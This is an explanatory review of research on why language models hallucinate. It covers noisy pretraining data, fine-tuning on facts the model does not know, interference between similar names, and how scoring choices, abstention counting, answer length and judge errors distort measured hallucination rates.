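Menus and advertisements take up part of a model's training, even though they contain few facts that the model could get wrong. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which various kinds of noise cut the amount of knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20. Even a modest loss of capacity would probably affect rare facts most, because the model has the fewest chances to learn them.

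Developers filter out much of this text, but automated filters can also remove useful pages on obscure subjects. If only two pages state a fact and the filter removes one, the fact becomes a monofact. Stricter filtering could therefore lower the average loss but increase hallucination about obscure subjects.

Benchmark scores may not reveal such a change. *Gaperon* (2025) trained French and English models on text selected for linguistic quality, which improved their general writing more than their benchmark scores. The paper also found benchmark questions in ordinary pretraining data and concluded that popular quality filters probably increase their share. A filter can then raise test scores because the model has seen the questions, without making it more reliable on others.

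Guo and colleagues tried to make models more resistant to noise by training them briefly on artificial sequences with simple patterns before normal pretraining. In a model with 160 million parameters, the benefit grew with the amount of noise. In a model with a billion parameters and 15% noise, training on 65 million artificial tokens first allowed it to reach the usual final loss with 49% less natural text. The method also lowered loss more on naturally noisy web pages than on cleaner ones. The researchers measured these benefits mainly in loss, so it is not known whether the method reduces hallucination.

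## Fine-tuning data and facts the model does not know

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Even correct answers can make bad examples if the model does not know the facts in them. If a model has no information about a place called Benedict, an example that gives the right location rewards it for naming a location without knowing it. The model may learn to answer whether or not it knows, which would cause errors on questions it could never answer. Storing the new fact may also disturb facts it already held, which would cause errors on questions it used to get right. Most experiments measure only the damage to old facts.

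### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Much of this research builds on Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, who fine-tuned a model on versions of a dataset with different shares of unknown facts. To sort the facts, they asked the model each question many times with different worked examples in the prompt. Their method, SliCK, has four categories:

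| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | – | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | – | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? |

Benedict is in Hubbard County, but when asked for its location, the model gave answers that included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. The categories describe one model's knowledge, so a fact can be unknown to one model and well known to another. They also depend on the number of attempts, since a model that gives the right answer once in a thousand samples will usually seem not to know it if sampled only a few times.

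According to the summary in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models may learn unknown facts more slowly than familiar ones and, after learning them, make more errors on facts they already knew. The paper also cites a study by Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning on widely known facts gave higher factual accuracy than fine-tuning on obscure ones.

### How new facts displace old ones

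In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. They then tested it on HighlyKnown facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. The error rate roughly tripled, although the training answers were correct. Without unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%. This control matters because a test of only well-known facts leaves little room for improvement, so some decline would be unsurprising.

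Accuracy fell more, from 64% to 43%, on MaybeKnown facts, which the model knew less well. On WeaklyKnown facts, accuracy was higher after training on the mixture (about 14%) than after training on known facts alone (4% to 5%). Leaving out unknown facts therefore protects what a model knows well but can make the facts it knows least harder to retrieve. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended with 85% to 86% accuracy on HighlyKnown facts when trained on the mixture and 95% to 97% when trained without unknown facts.

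The researchers tested several remedies on the small model:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, so this method suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style rather than facts. Training only the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network, caused as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. The paper is inconsistent about how well the attention method works, because its appendix states that training the whole attention block is not enough and that only a single part of it should change.

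Self-distillation allows the model to learn new facts. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions:

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × difference from the copy's predictions.

With λ = 1, this removed 12.8 points of error, or 58% of the errors left by ordinary fine-tuning. A smaller λ allowed more forgetting, and a larger one slowed the learning of new facts. Four other methods restrict the model's parameters instead of its predictions. The best of these was LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, but it removed only 5.4 points.

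In a related test, applying the penalty to only the 76 most probable tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit. The penalty seems to help by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers.

"New facts learned" means that the model can answer the questions it was trained on, which is an easy test. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data but could not retrieve any facts about new entities with uncommon names. Developers who fine-tune a model to add knowledge may therefore damage what it already knows without reliably teaching it new facts.

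### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model may have learned to guess, it may have run out of storage capacity, or new facts may have interfered with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

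With a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while identifiers lowered it by about 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. If it had learned to guess or run out of capacity, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. In a test with 10,000 facts, realistic names lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. Replacing parts of those names with identifier tokens reduced the loss in steps to 7.2 and 3.8 points, and using pure identifiers reduced it to 2.1.

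The researchers explain this by treating the model as a memory in which similar names have overlapping internal representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan:

change in Milan's score for Greece = step size × effect on "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan.

A model loses a fact when a wrong answer's score rises above the right answer's, so facts whose right answer has only a small lead are the most easily lost. This fits the larger losses among MaybeKnown facts.

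Kaplan and colleagues present their theory as qualitative, and it fits the numbers less well. It predicts that forgetting grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with old ones. The identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities in the model's last layer, so a million of them should contribute at least 200,000 (0.45² × 1,000,000). Ten thousand realistic names can contribute at most 10,000, yet they caused more forgetting. The similarity measure may include features that all names share and that cause no interference.

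The experiment is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but it does not rule out guessing as a cause of other hallucinations, because the test contained only questions whose answers the model had known.

### Different types of knowledge and task

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples in their training data. For their own experiments, they invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. In four further runs, they replaced all the training questions about one attribute with questions about people the model had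 never seen.

| Attribute replaced with unknown facts | Accuracy on it before replacement | Accuracy on it after replacement | Accuracy on real Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.9% |
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Degree subject | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

In each run, 25% of the facts were unknown, all of them in the one replaced attribute. Accuracy on that attribute fell by about half or more, while accuracy on the other three fell by only 1.5 points on average. Reporting only the overall share of unknown facts would hide this difference.

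Keeping some known examples of the same attribute considerably limited the damage from unknown facts. When Dang and colleagues gradually replaced known facts with unknown ones, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated. But even a few unknown facts did severe damage once they also removed the remaining known examples of that attribute. Removing examples also gives the model less practice with that type of question, and a run with an equally small number of known examples would show how much of the damage this explains.

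Results varied across reasoning tasks. When the training examples for one task were about people the model did not know, accuracy at adding ten years to a person's death year fell from 67.7% to 9.1%. Accuracy at naming which of two people died first fell only from 91.4% to 84.9%, perhaps because a guess is right half the time.

The damage spread more to questions with similar wording than to reworded questions with the same meaning. For example, unknown facts in questions about whether a birth year is odd would do more damage to the nearly identical question about whether the year is even than to a thorough rewording of the original. Across tasks, the average loss was 16.6% for questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and 6.7% for questions with different wording but the same meaning. This result, like the experiment with Bergadena, suggests that surface similarity matters.

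The order of the examples also mattered. When Dang and colleagues placed known facts in the last 20% of training on a mostly unknown set, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples gave worse results. The researchers attribute the benefit to attention, because the model attended less to the person's name after learning unknown facts and more after learning known ones.

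### Scattered and repeated errors

Fine-tuning data can also be wrong. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how false training answers lead to delusions, which it defines as wrong answers the model gives with higher confidence than its average for right answers.

One study used questions about fictional entities, so that the model's earlier knowledge could not affect the results, and made 20 training variations of each question. It varied the proportion of noisy data from 0% to 100% in eleven levels. At each level, the share of false answers that were identical was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which gave 44 combinations with 620 questions each.

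More noise lowered accuracy and produced more confident errors, and both changes were faster when the false answers were more repetitive. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 60% of the training answers to a question are false and the model's probabilities match the training frequencies:

| False answers that are identical | Probability of the repeated false answer | Probability of the right answer | Greedy answer | Noise level above which greedy decoding fails |
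|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% | Wrong | 50% |
| 75% | 45% | 40% | Wrong | 57% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | Right | 67% |
| 25% | 15% | 40% | Right | 80% |

As with Krestnikov's false mathematical rules, a low temperature would help only where the errors are scattered enough.

Xu and colleagues describe the most scattered errors inconsistently, reporting both that confident errors (delusions) rose more slowly with noise and that they declined. Their definition also makes the comparison harder, because the threshold for a delusion depends on the model's confidence in right answers, which noise can lower. In the table, an answer with a probability of 45% would count as a delusion if right answers averaged 40%.

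Even a model trained on 30,271 correct examples made 206 confident errors. Each question it got wrong in this way resembled an average of 27 others that all shared one answer. After the researchers removed similar examples and retrained the model, the share of confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1%. However, their removal rule would also remove the 206 questions, so the remaining set may have been easier.

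They also tried to teach models to abstain by replacing wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know". When half of the examples had this reply, Llama-3.1-8B declined 91.3% of the questions it had previously got wrong with ordinary confidence and 72.7% of those it had got confidently wrong. But it declined 56.9% of all questions after previously answering 69.3% correctly, so at least 26% of all questions were ones it had answered correctly before and now declined.

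### Noise inside the model

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce hallucination by adding small random numbers to the model's internal calculations during fine-tuning. This is compatible with the results above because the training text stays the same. For a question about the capital of France, the target answer is still "Paris", and the model learns to give it despite the noise. False training data would change the target to "Lyon", so the model would learn the error.

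The method, NoiseFiT, chooses which layers to disturb by measuring how strongly noise affects them. Besides the usual loss on the training answers, it penalises differences between predictions with and without noise, and between two noisy runs. Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 832 simple questions and tested them on 208 others, with five answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. Another language model graded the answers. These are the scores for four models, where higher means fewer hallucinations:

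| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Noise, worst setting | Noise, average of four settings | Noise, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 54.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50.6% | 47.6% | 43.8% | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4% | 28.8% | 30.2% | 33.2% | 36.6% |

The best settings gained 1.8 to 7.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but choosing the best setting after seeing the test results exaggerates the benefit. The average gain ranged from 0.3 to 4.4 points, and the worst setting scored below ordinary fine-tuning for three of the four models. For Mistral-7B, the best setting scored 78.4%, compared with 77.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

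Even these gains may not come from the noise, since NoiseFiT also changes the loss. A run with noise and only the usual loss would help to separate the two effects. A run with the extra penalties but no noise would not work as a control, because the penalties compare predictions that would be identical without noise. The paper's significance tests compare the noisy versions with the base model, so they do not establish an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

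### How the number of training passes changes the result

The measured harm from unknown facts can depend on when training stops. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, including unknown facts lowered accuracy on known facts by only about 3 points when accuracy peaked early in training, but by 18 points at the end. A team that compared datasets with and without unknown facts after one or two passes might conclude that unknown facts do little harm.

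The measured benefit of a remedy can even change sign. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and tested it on 229 facts it already knew well. These are its accuracies after each pass:

| Training method | Start | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
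| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

After three passes, self-distillation was 2.2 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and after five it was 5.7 points better. The 2.2-point difference is only five questions and could be due to chance, but a test that stopped after three passes would have shown no benefit.

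More passes can also reduce errors. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on clean data for ten passes, it became more accurate and made fewer confident errors. They tested the model on facts in the training data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues tested facts outside it, so the same training could improve one measure while worsening the other.

Dang and colleagues found much less dependence on the number of passes. Accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by 52% of its original value after one pass, 54% after three, 53% after five and 49% after twenty. The model had learned only about half of the unknown facts after three passes and more than 95% after twenty, so learning the rest did not reduce accuracy on that attribute any further. This fits better with the model learning early on to guess whenever a question concerns that attribute than with the gradual overwriting of old facts.

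The number of passes over the data is also an incomplete measure of training, because the number of parameter updates per pass can vary. In a separate experiment with continued pretraining, Dang and colleagues reduced the number of examples per update from 16 to 1, which gave 16 times as many updates with the same data and number of passes. Training on unknown birth years lowered accuracy on known ones by 9.5 points with 16 examples per update (from 65.5% to 56.0%) and by 40 points with one example per update (from 41.9% to 1.9%).

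## Scoring choices that create or hide a sensitivity

A measured hallucination rate depends on the scoring procedure as well as the model. Changing the temperature, input length or reasoning effort can affect the scoring, for example by producing more failed replies or longer answers. The measured rate can then change even though the model is as reliable as before, or stay the same even though the model has become less reliable.

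### Failed answers

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Llama 3.1 8B's loop rate at 128K tokens was 14.05% at T = 0 and 2.05% at T = 1. Suppose that 30% of the replies that do finish are hallucinations at both temperatures (an invented figure). The measured rate then depends on what the tester does with the failed replies:

| Treatment of failed replies | T = 0 | T = 1 | Apparent effect of the higher temperature |
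|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 30.0% | 30.0% | None |
| Counted as errors | 39.8% | 31.4% | Falls by 8.4 points |
| Counted as free of hallucination | 25.8% | 29.4% | Rises by 3.6 points |
| Left out at T = 0, errors at T = 1 | 30.0% | 31.4% | Rises by 1.4 points |
| Errors at T = 0, left out at T = 1 | 39.8% | 30.0% | Falls by 9.8 points |

Software can apply the last two rules by accident. If looping output exceeds a time limit, the program may discard it as a failed call, but if it reaches the length limit first, the grader receives the text and marks it wrong. Automatic retries also affect the two temperatures differently, because a second attempt at T = 1 will often succeed, while one at T = 0 will usually produce the same loop.

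The example in the table assumes that failures occur at random, and only under that assumption does leaving out failed replies look harmless. But loops mostly affect the harder aggregation questions, and Roig found that Qwen3-4B's loop rate rose from 0.3% at 32K to 37.0% at 200K. Excluding replies that loop would therefore mean comparing nearly the whole test at 32K with an easier subset at 200K.

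Empty replies raise the same problem. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, received empty replies from one preview version of Gemini on 24.5% of 800 calls and from another on 43.8%. The two models have nearly the same accuracy, 89.6% and 89.3%, if empty replies are excluded, but about 68% and 50% if they are counted as errors. The benchmark left both models out of its main comparison because the failures seemed to come from the service.

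Excluding even a few replies can matter when the effect under study is small. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, excludes replies that its program cannot read. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%, a change as large as the biggest temperature effect that Tighidet and colleagues measured.

A tester should also find out why replies fail. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec scored 1.0% on questions where the median for other models was 91.9%. The wording of the prompt template had caused it to return nothing on 490 of 500 questions. Output limits are another common cause of failure. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that fixed limits cut off 65% of answers on one benchmark and 57% on another, and it recommends limits that cut off fewer than 5%. Output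 limits matter in any test of reasoning effort because higher effort uses more of the limit.

*ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, handles failures sensibly by counting every output in its official score and separately reporting success among outputs that contain an answer, as a diagnostic. Publishing both figures with the number of failures at each setting would let readers rebuild the first three rows of the table.

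### Abstentions

The way abstentions are counted can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. With short inputs, it gets 400 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 300. With long inputs, it gets 300 right and 250 wrong, and abstains on 450. As inputs get longer, the share of wrong answers falls from 30% to 25% of all questions but rises from 43% to 45% of the questions the model answered.

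| Measure | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 30% | 25% |
| Wrong answers, out of attempted questions | 43% | 45% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 36% |
| Wrong answers and abstentions, out of all questions | 60% | 70% |

Hallucination falls with length on two of these measures and rises on the other two. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, uses the last rule and counts refusals as hallucinations, so an instruction that turned every wrong answer into "I don't know" would not lower the measured hallucination rate.

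### Answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* tested several hallucination detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of factual questions. One of them, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. It scored 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, on the same scale as in the section on temperature, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

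Length alone did almost as well. The variation in length among the ten answers scored 0.75 for Llama, and their average length scored 0.71 for Mistral. Choosing the best of three length measures for each model inflates these scores, but even the length of a single answer scored 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral.

Wrong answers tended to be longer. The paper suggests that a model elaborates to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. The refusals may explain part of the link, since a sentence declining to answer is longer than a name or a date.

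Some scoring methods penalise length directly. ROUGE-L, a popular measure, compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. If the answer has n words and contains all r words of the reference in order, its score is

2r / (n + r).

Many studies of detectors label an answer a hallucination if it scores below a threshold such as 0.3. With a two-word reference such as "Buenos Aires", every answer of 12 words or more scores below 0.3, however accurate it is. "The capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires, which lies on the Río de la Plata" scores 0.24. A false answer can score far higher. If the reference is "Congress voted for independence on 2 July 1776", the same sentence with "4 July" matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.88.

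Anything that makes answers longer, such as a higher reasoning effort, can therefore raise a hallucination rate based on word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. On one dataset, four repetitions raised the detection score from 0.85 to 0.96.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* when such scoring errors do harm. If the labels are wrong at random, all detectors' scores move towards 0.5 but keep their order. For example, if a tenth of the answers in each labelled group belong in the other, a detector with a true score of 0.80 will appear to score 0.74, and one with 0.70 will appear to score 0.66. But if the labelling errors and the detector's output both depend on length, the detector gains an advantage or disadvantage that more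 data will not remove.

In their tests, length-based detectors did well when word overlap decided which answers were correct, but came last when another language model judged the answers. This conflicts with *The Illusion of Progress*, where length-based detectors also did well with a model as judge. The two studies used different models and detectors, so it is unclear how strongly length indicates error. That probably depends on the model and on how the study treats refusals.

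Comparing only answers of similar length can still bias the results. The setting affects length, so the long answers at one setting may belong to different questions from the long answers at another. Reporting average length at each setting and counting errors in more than one way is safer.

### Errors per answer, per claim and per correct fact

Suppose one setting produces answers with 5 claims and another produces answers with 20, and that 5% of claims are false in both. In the longer answers, many of the true claims repeat one another, which leaves 8 distinct correct facts. (All these figures are invented.)

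| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 5 | 20 |
| False claims per answer | 0.25 | 1 |
| Distinct correct facts per answer | 4.75 | 8 |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 23% | 64% |
| False claims, out of all claims | 5% | 5% |
| False claims per 100 distinct correct facts | 5.3 | 12.5 |

The fourth row assumes that errors occur independently (1 − 0.95⁵ and 1 − 0.95²⁰). The rate per answer nearly triples even though each claim is just as reliable. The rate per answer suits a user who must discard any document that contains an error. The rate per claim suits a researcher who wants to know whether the model has become less reliable, but padding an answer with obvious truths lowers it. Dividing the number of errors by the number of distinct correct facts shows how many errors a reader must accept for each fact gained.

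A rate per answer can also reach its ceiling. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, the graders treated each set of five questions about a long document as one item and labelled every usable reply from Llama 3.3 70B a hallucination. No change of setting could have raised that rate, and the researchers could not score any detector on those replies because there were no correct ones for comparison.

### Bins without questions

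Sorting questions by length can create a false trend. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025), in *SYMLoc*, tested whether features such as negation or numbers in a question lead to hallucination, and reported the rates by question length. For TruthfulQA questions with 40 or more tokens, the rate for negation is 0% in all five models. The paper explains that a 0% entry means the group contained no questions with that feature, but a reader who missed this might conclude that longer questions prevent hallucination.

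The other entries are misleading too. Gemma-2-2B's rate for negation seems to climb with length, from 7% to 16% to 40%. The figures fit a calculation that divides the errors on negation questions by all the questions in the group, including those without a negation:

| Question length (tokens) | All questions | Wrong answers to negation questions | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 433 | 31 | 7.16% |
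| 10–19 | 325 | 53 | 16.31% |
| 20–29 | 45 | 18 | 40.00% |
| 30–39 | 10 | 4 | 40.00% |
| 40–49 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The wrong answers add up to 106, which matches the paper's overall rate of 99.07% (106 out of 107) for negation in this model. The model therefore failed on all but one of the negation questions, whatever their length. The apparent rise with length occurs only because longer questions more often contain a negation.

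Printing the number of relevant questions beside each rate, and a dash where there are none, would prevent both mistakes and show which rates rest on too little data. Even a genuine 0 out of 3 is compatible with a true rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level.

### Detectors that depend on temperature

A detector that compares several samples responds to temperature even if the model's knowledge stays the same. In the Bank of Canada example, the entropy of the answers is 0 at T = 0, 0.59 at T = 0.5, 0.90 at T = 1 and 1.04 at T = 2. With an alarm threshold of 0.8, the detector would flag the question at T = 1 but not at T = 0.5. A team that used the share of flagged answers as its hallucination rate would report an increase with temperature that comes from how the detector works.

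More varied samples do not reliably improve detection either. In the temperature sweep in *From Tokens to Semantics*, a trained detector that combined differences in meaning with token probabilities scored 0.700 at T = 0.5 and 0.461 at T = 1.2 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts, its score rose from 0.634 to 0.706. Each set had about 200 questions, and the study's confidence intervals at its standard temperature mostly extend about 0.1 either way, so chance could easily explain the rise on HotpotQA but is less likely to explain the larger fall on AmbigQA.

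On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose samples all had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the detector more differences to work with. On AmbigQA, differences between samples are a poor sign of error because several answers can be right. For a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, for example, the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15. Detectors that compare samples also miss errors that every sample repeats. Among hallucinated answers, the share whose samples all had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

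Drawing the detector's samples at a fixed temperature avoids some of this. *The Illusion of Progress* graded an answer generated at T = 0.1 and drew ten further samples at T = 1 for the detectors. In a temperature sweep, only the temperature of the graded answer should change.

Detectors based on token probabilities have a different problem, because OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically report probabilities computed at T = 1, whatever temperature the user chose (Moslonka and colleagues, 2025, *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*). In the Bank of Canada example, the model would pick "raise" with probability 0.78 at T = 0.5 and 0.47 at T = 2, but the reported figure would be 0.60 both times.

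This keeps a detector stable across temperatures, which Moslonka and colleagues count as an advantage. It could also mislead someone who plots the model's reported confidence against temperature and mistakes a nearly flat line for robustness. The first token of a reply provides a simple check, since its scores depend only on the prompt. If its reported probability is the same at two temperatures known to take effect, the service is not adjusting the reported probabilities for temperature.

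### Validating a judge at every setting

Model judges agree with people better than word overlap does. Santilli and colleagues found this with 450 answers that people had labelled, and *The Illusion of Progress* found it with 200. But judges still make errors, and a test of sensitivity needs those errors to stay the same from one setting to the next. If h is the true hallucination rate, s the share of hallucinations the judge catches and f the share of sound answers it wrongly flags, then

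measured rate = s × h + f × (1 − h).

Suppose a mitigation method cuts the true hallucination rate from 20% to 10% on both short and long inputs. Suppose also that the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound answers at both lengths, but catches 90% of hallucinations on short inputs and only 70% on long ones, perhaps because it misses details in a long source.

| | Measured rate, method off | Measured rate, method on | Measured gain |
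|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs | 22.0% | 13.5% | 8.5 points |
| Long inputs | 18.0% | 11.5% | 6.5 points |

The model seems to hallucinate less on long inputs, and the method seems to help less there. Neither is true. If s and f are known for each length, the formula can be turned round:

h = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

For long inputs without the method, this gives (0.18 − 0.05)/0.65, which is the true 20%. The correction also assumes the judge is equally accurate with the method on and off. That assumption fails when the method and the scoring share a component, as in the CV experiment, where the defence and the evaluation used the same code.

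Published checks of judges rarely cover several settings. In an unusually thorough check, Moslonka and colleagues had people label 1,333 answers and found that their judge agreed on 95.7% of them. But they generated the answers at T = 1, so the result does not show how the judge would do at other temperatures. The 4.3% disagreement is also larger than most of the temperature effects in earlier sections. If the judge overcounted hallucinations at one temperature and undercounted them at another, its errors could produce an effect of that size.

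Comparing several judges can expose a bad one, but agreement between them cannot replace human labels, because judges can share a bias. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five models score the output of a dental hygiene coach, and one judge raised hallucination flags that none of the others supported. They also compared two coaching models with and without truncated replies, and found that one model's apparent lead depended partly on those replies.

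A sound validation uses a random sample of answers at each setting, with the method on and with it off, labelled by people who don't know the setting or the judge's verdict. The precision of the estimate of s depends more on the number of hallucinations in the sample than on its total size. Among 200 answers with a 20% hallucination rate, only 40 are hallucinations, so an estimate of 90% for s would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 140 hallucinations, or roughly 700 answers per setting. Labelling extra answers that the judge has flagged reduces the total labelling needed, but the tester must then weight the results to match the share of flagged answers in the full set.

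## Designing and reading a robustness test

Suppose a company uses an open-weight model to answer questions about contracts. It wants to know whether an instruction to abstain still prevents fabrication when the input is long and the temperature is high. The figures are invented, but the calculations apply to any test of this kind.

### The conditions

The instruction tells the model to answer only from the contracts and to reply "not stated" if they don't contain the answer. When the instruction is off, a neutral sentence of the same length replaces it. The company tests three input lengths (8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens) and three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). A crossed design includes every combination of levels, which here makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 conditions.

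All 18 conditions use the same 1,800 questions. Half of the questions ask for something the relevant contract doesn't mention, and the company uses these to measure the fabrication rate. The other half have an answer, so they show whether the instruction also makes the model abstain when it shouldn't. To lengthen an input, the company adds other contracts around the relevant one and checks that they neither supply nor contradict the answer. The questions therefore stay the same at every length, whereas Roig's study used different ones.

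The whole test takes 32,400 answers and about 1.8 billion input tokens, with three quarters of the tokens at the longest length. The program should send the requests in random order. If it ran T = 0 on Monday and T = 1 on Tuesday, a software update in between would look like an effect of temperature.

### What varying one factor at a time would miss

Suppose these are the true fabrication rates at the shortest and longest inputs and the lowest and highest temperatures:

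| Input and temperature | Instruction off | Instruction on | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, T = 0 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 50% |
| Short, T = 1 | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 50% |
| Long, T = 0 | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 50% |
| Long, T = 1 | 22% | 20% | 2 points | 9% |

A tester who varies one factor at a time starts from a baseline, such as short inputs at T = 0 without the instruction, and changes one setting in each further run. This gives four of the eight rates. The instruction seems to halve fabrication, while long inputs seem to double it and the higher temperature seems to raise it by a fifth. Multiplying the 10% baseline rate by these effects predicts a rate of 10% × 0.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 12% for long inputs at T = 1 with the instruction, but the true rate is 20%.

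A more careful tester might measure fabrication with and without the instruction under three conditions: at the baseline, with long inputs, and at the high temperature. The instruction halves fabrication each time, so the tester would report that it is robust to both factors. But it almost stops working when long inputs and a high temperature are combined, which only a test of that combination would show.

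Interactions can be larger than the effects of single factors in real data too. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages, a total of 2,464 combinations. They measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its own texts for and against a position. Language alone explained 1.01% of the variance, while the interaction between language and topic explained 6.42%. A study of one topic would have found a political lean for each language, but most of that lean would not have carried over to other topics.

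Crossing also makes better use of the answers. If a tester spreads 4,000 answers over the four one-at-a-time conditions, only 2,000 of them help to estimate the effect of the instruction. All 4,000 help to estimate its average effect if they are spread over all eight combinations. But each condition then has half as many answers, so the rate measured in each one is less certain.

### Chosen levels and random samples

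The company tests temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 because it might use those settings, but its questions represent thousands of others that customers will ask. Statisticians therefore call temperature a fixed factor here and the questions a random one.

| Factor | Type | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, input length, temperature, model | Fixed | A separate rate for each level |
| Questions, contracts, wordings, runs | Random | An average, with a margin of error that allows for a new sample |

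Messing (2026) makes the same division in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and compares temperature to the dose of a drug. Adding questions makes an average more precise, but averaging over temperatures gives a rate that no user experiences, since each user gets one setting.

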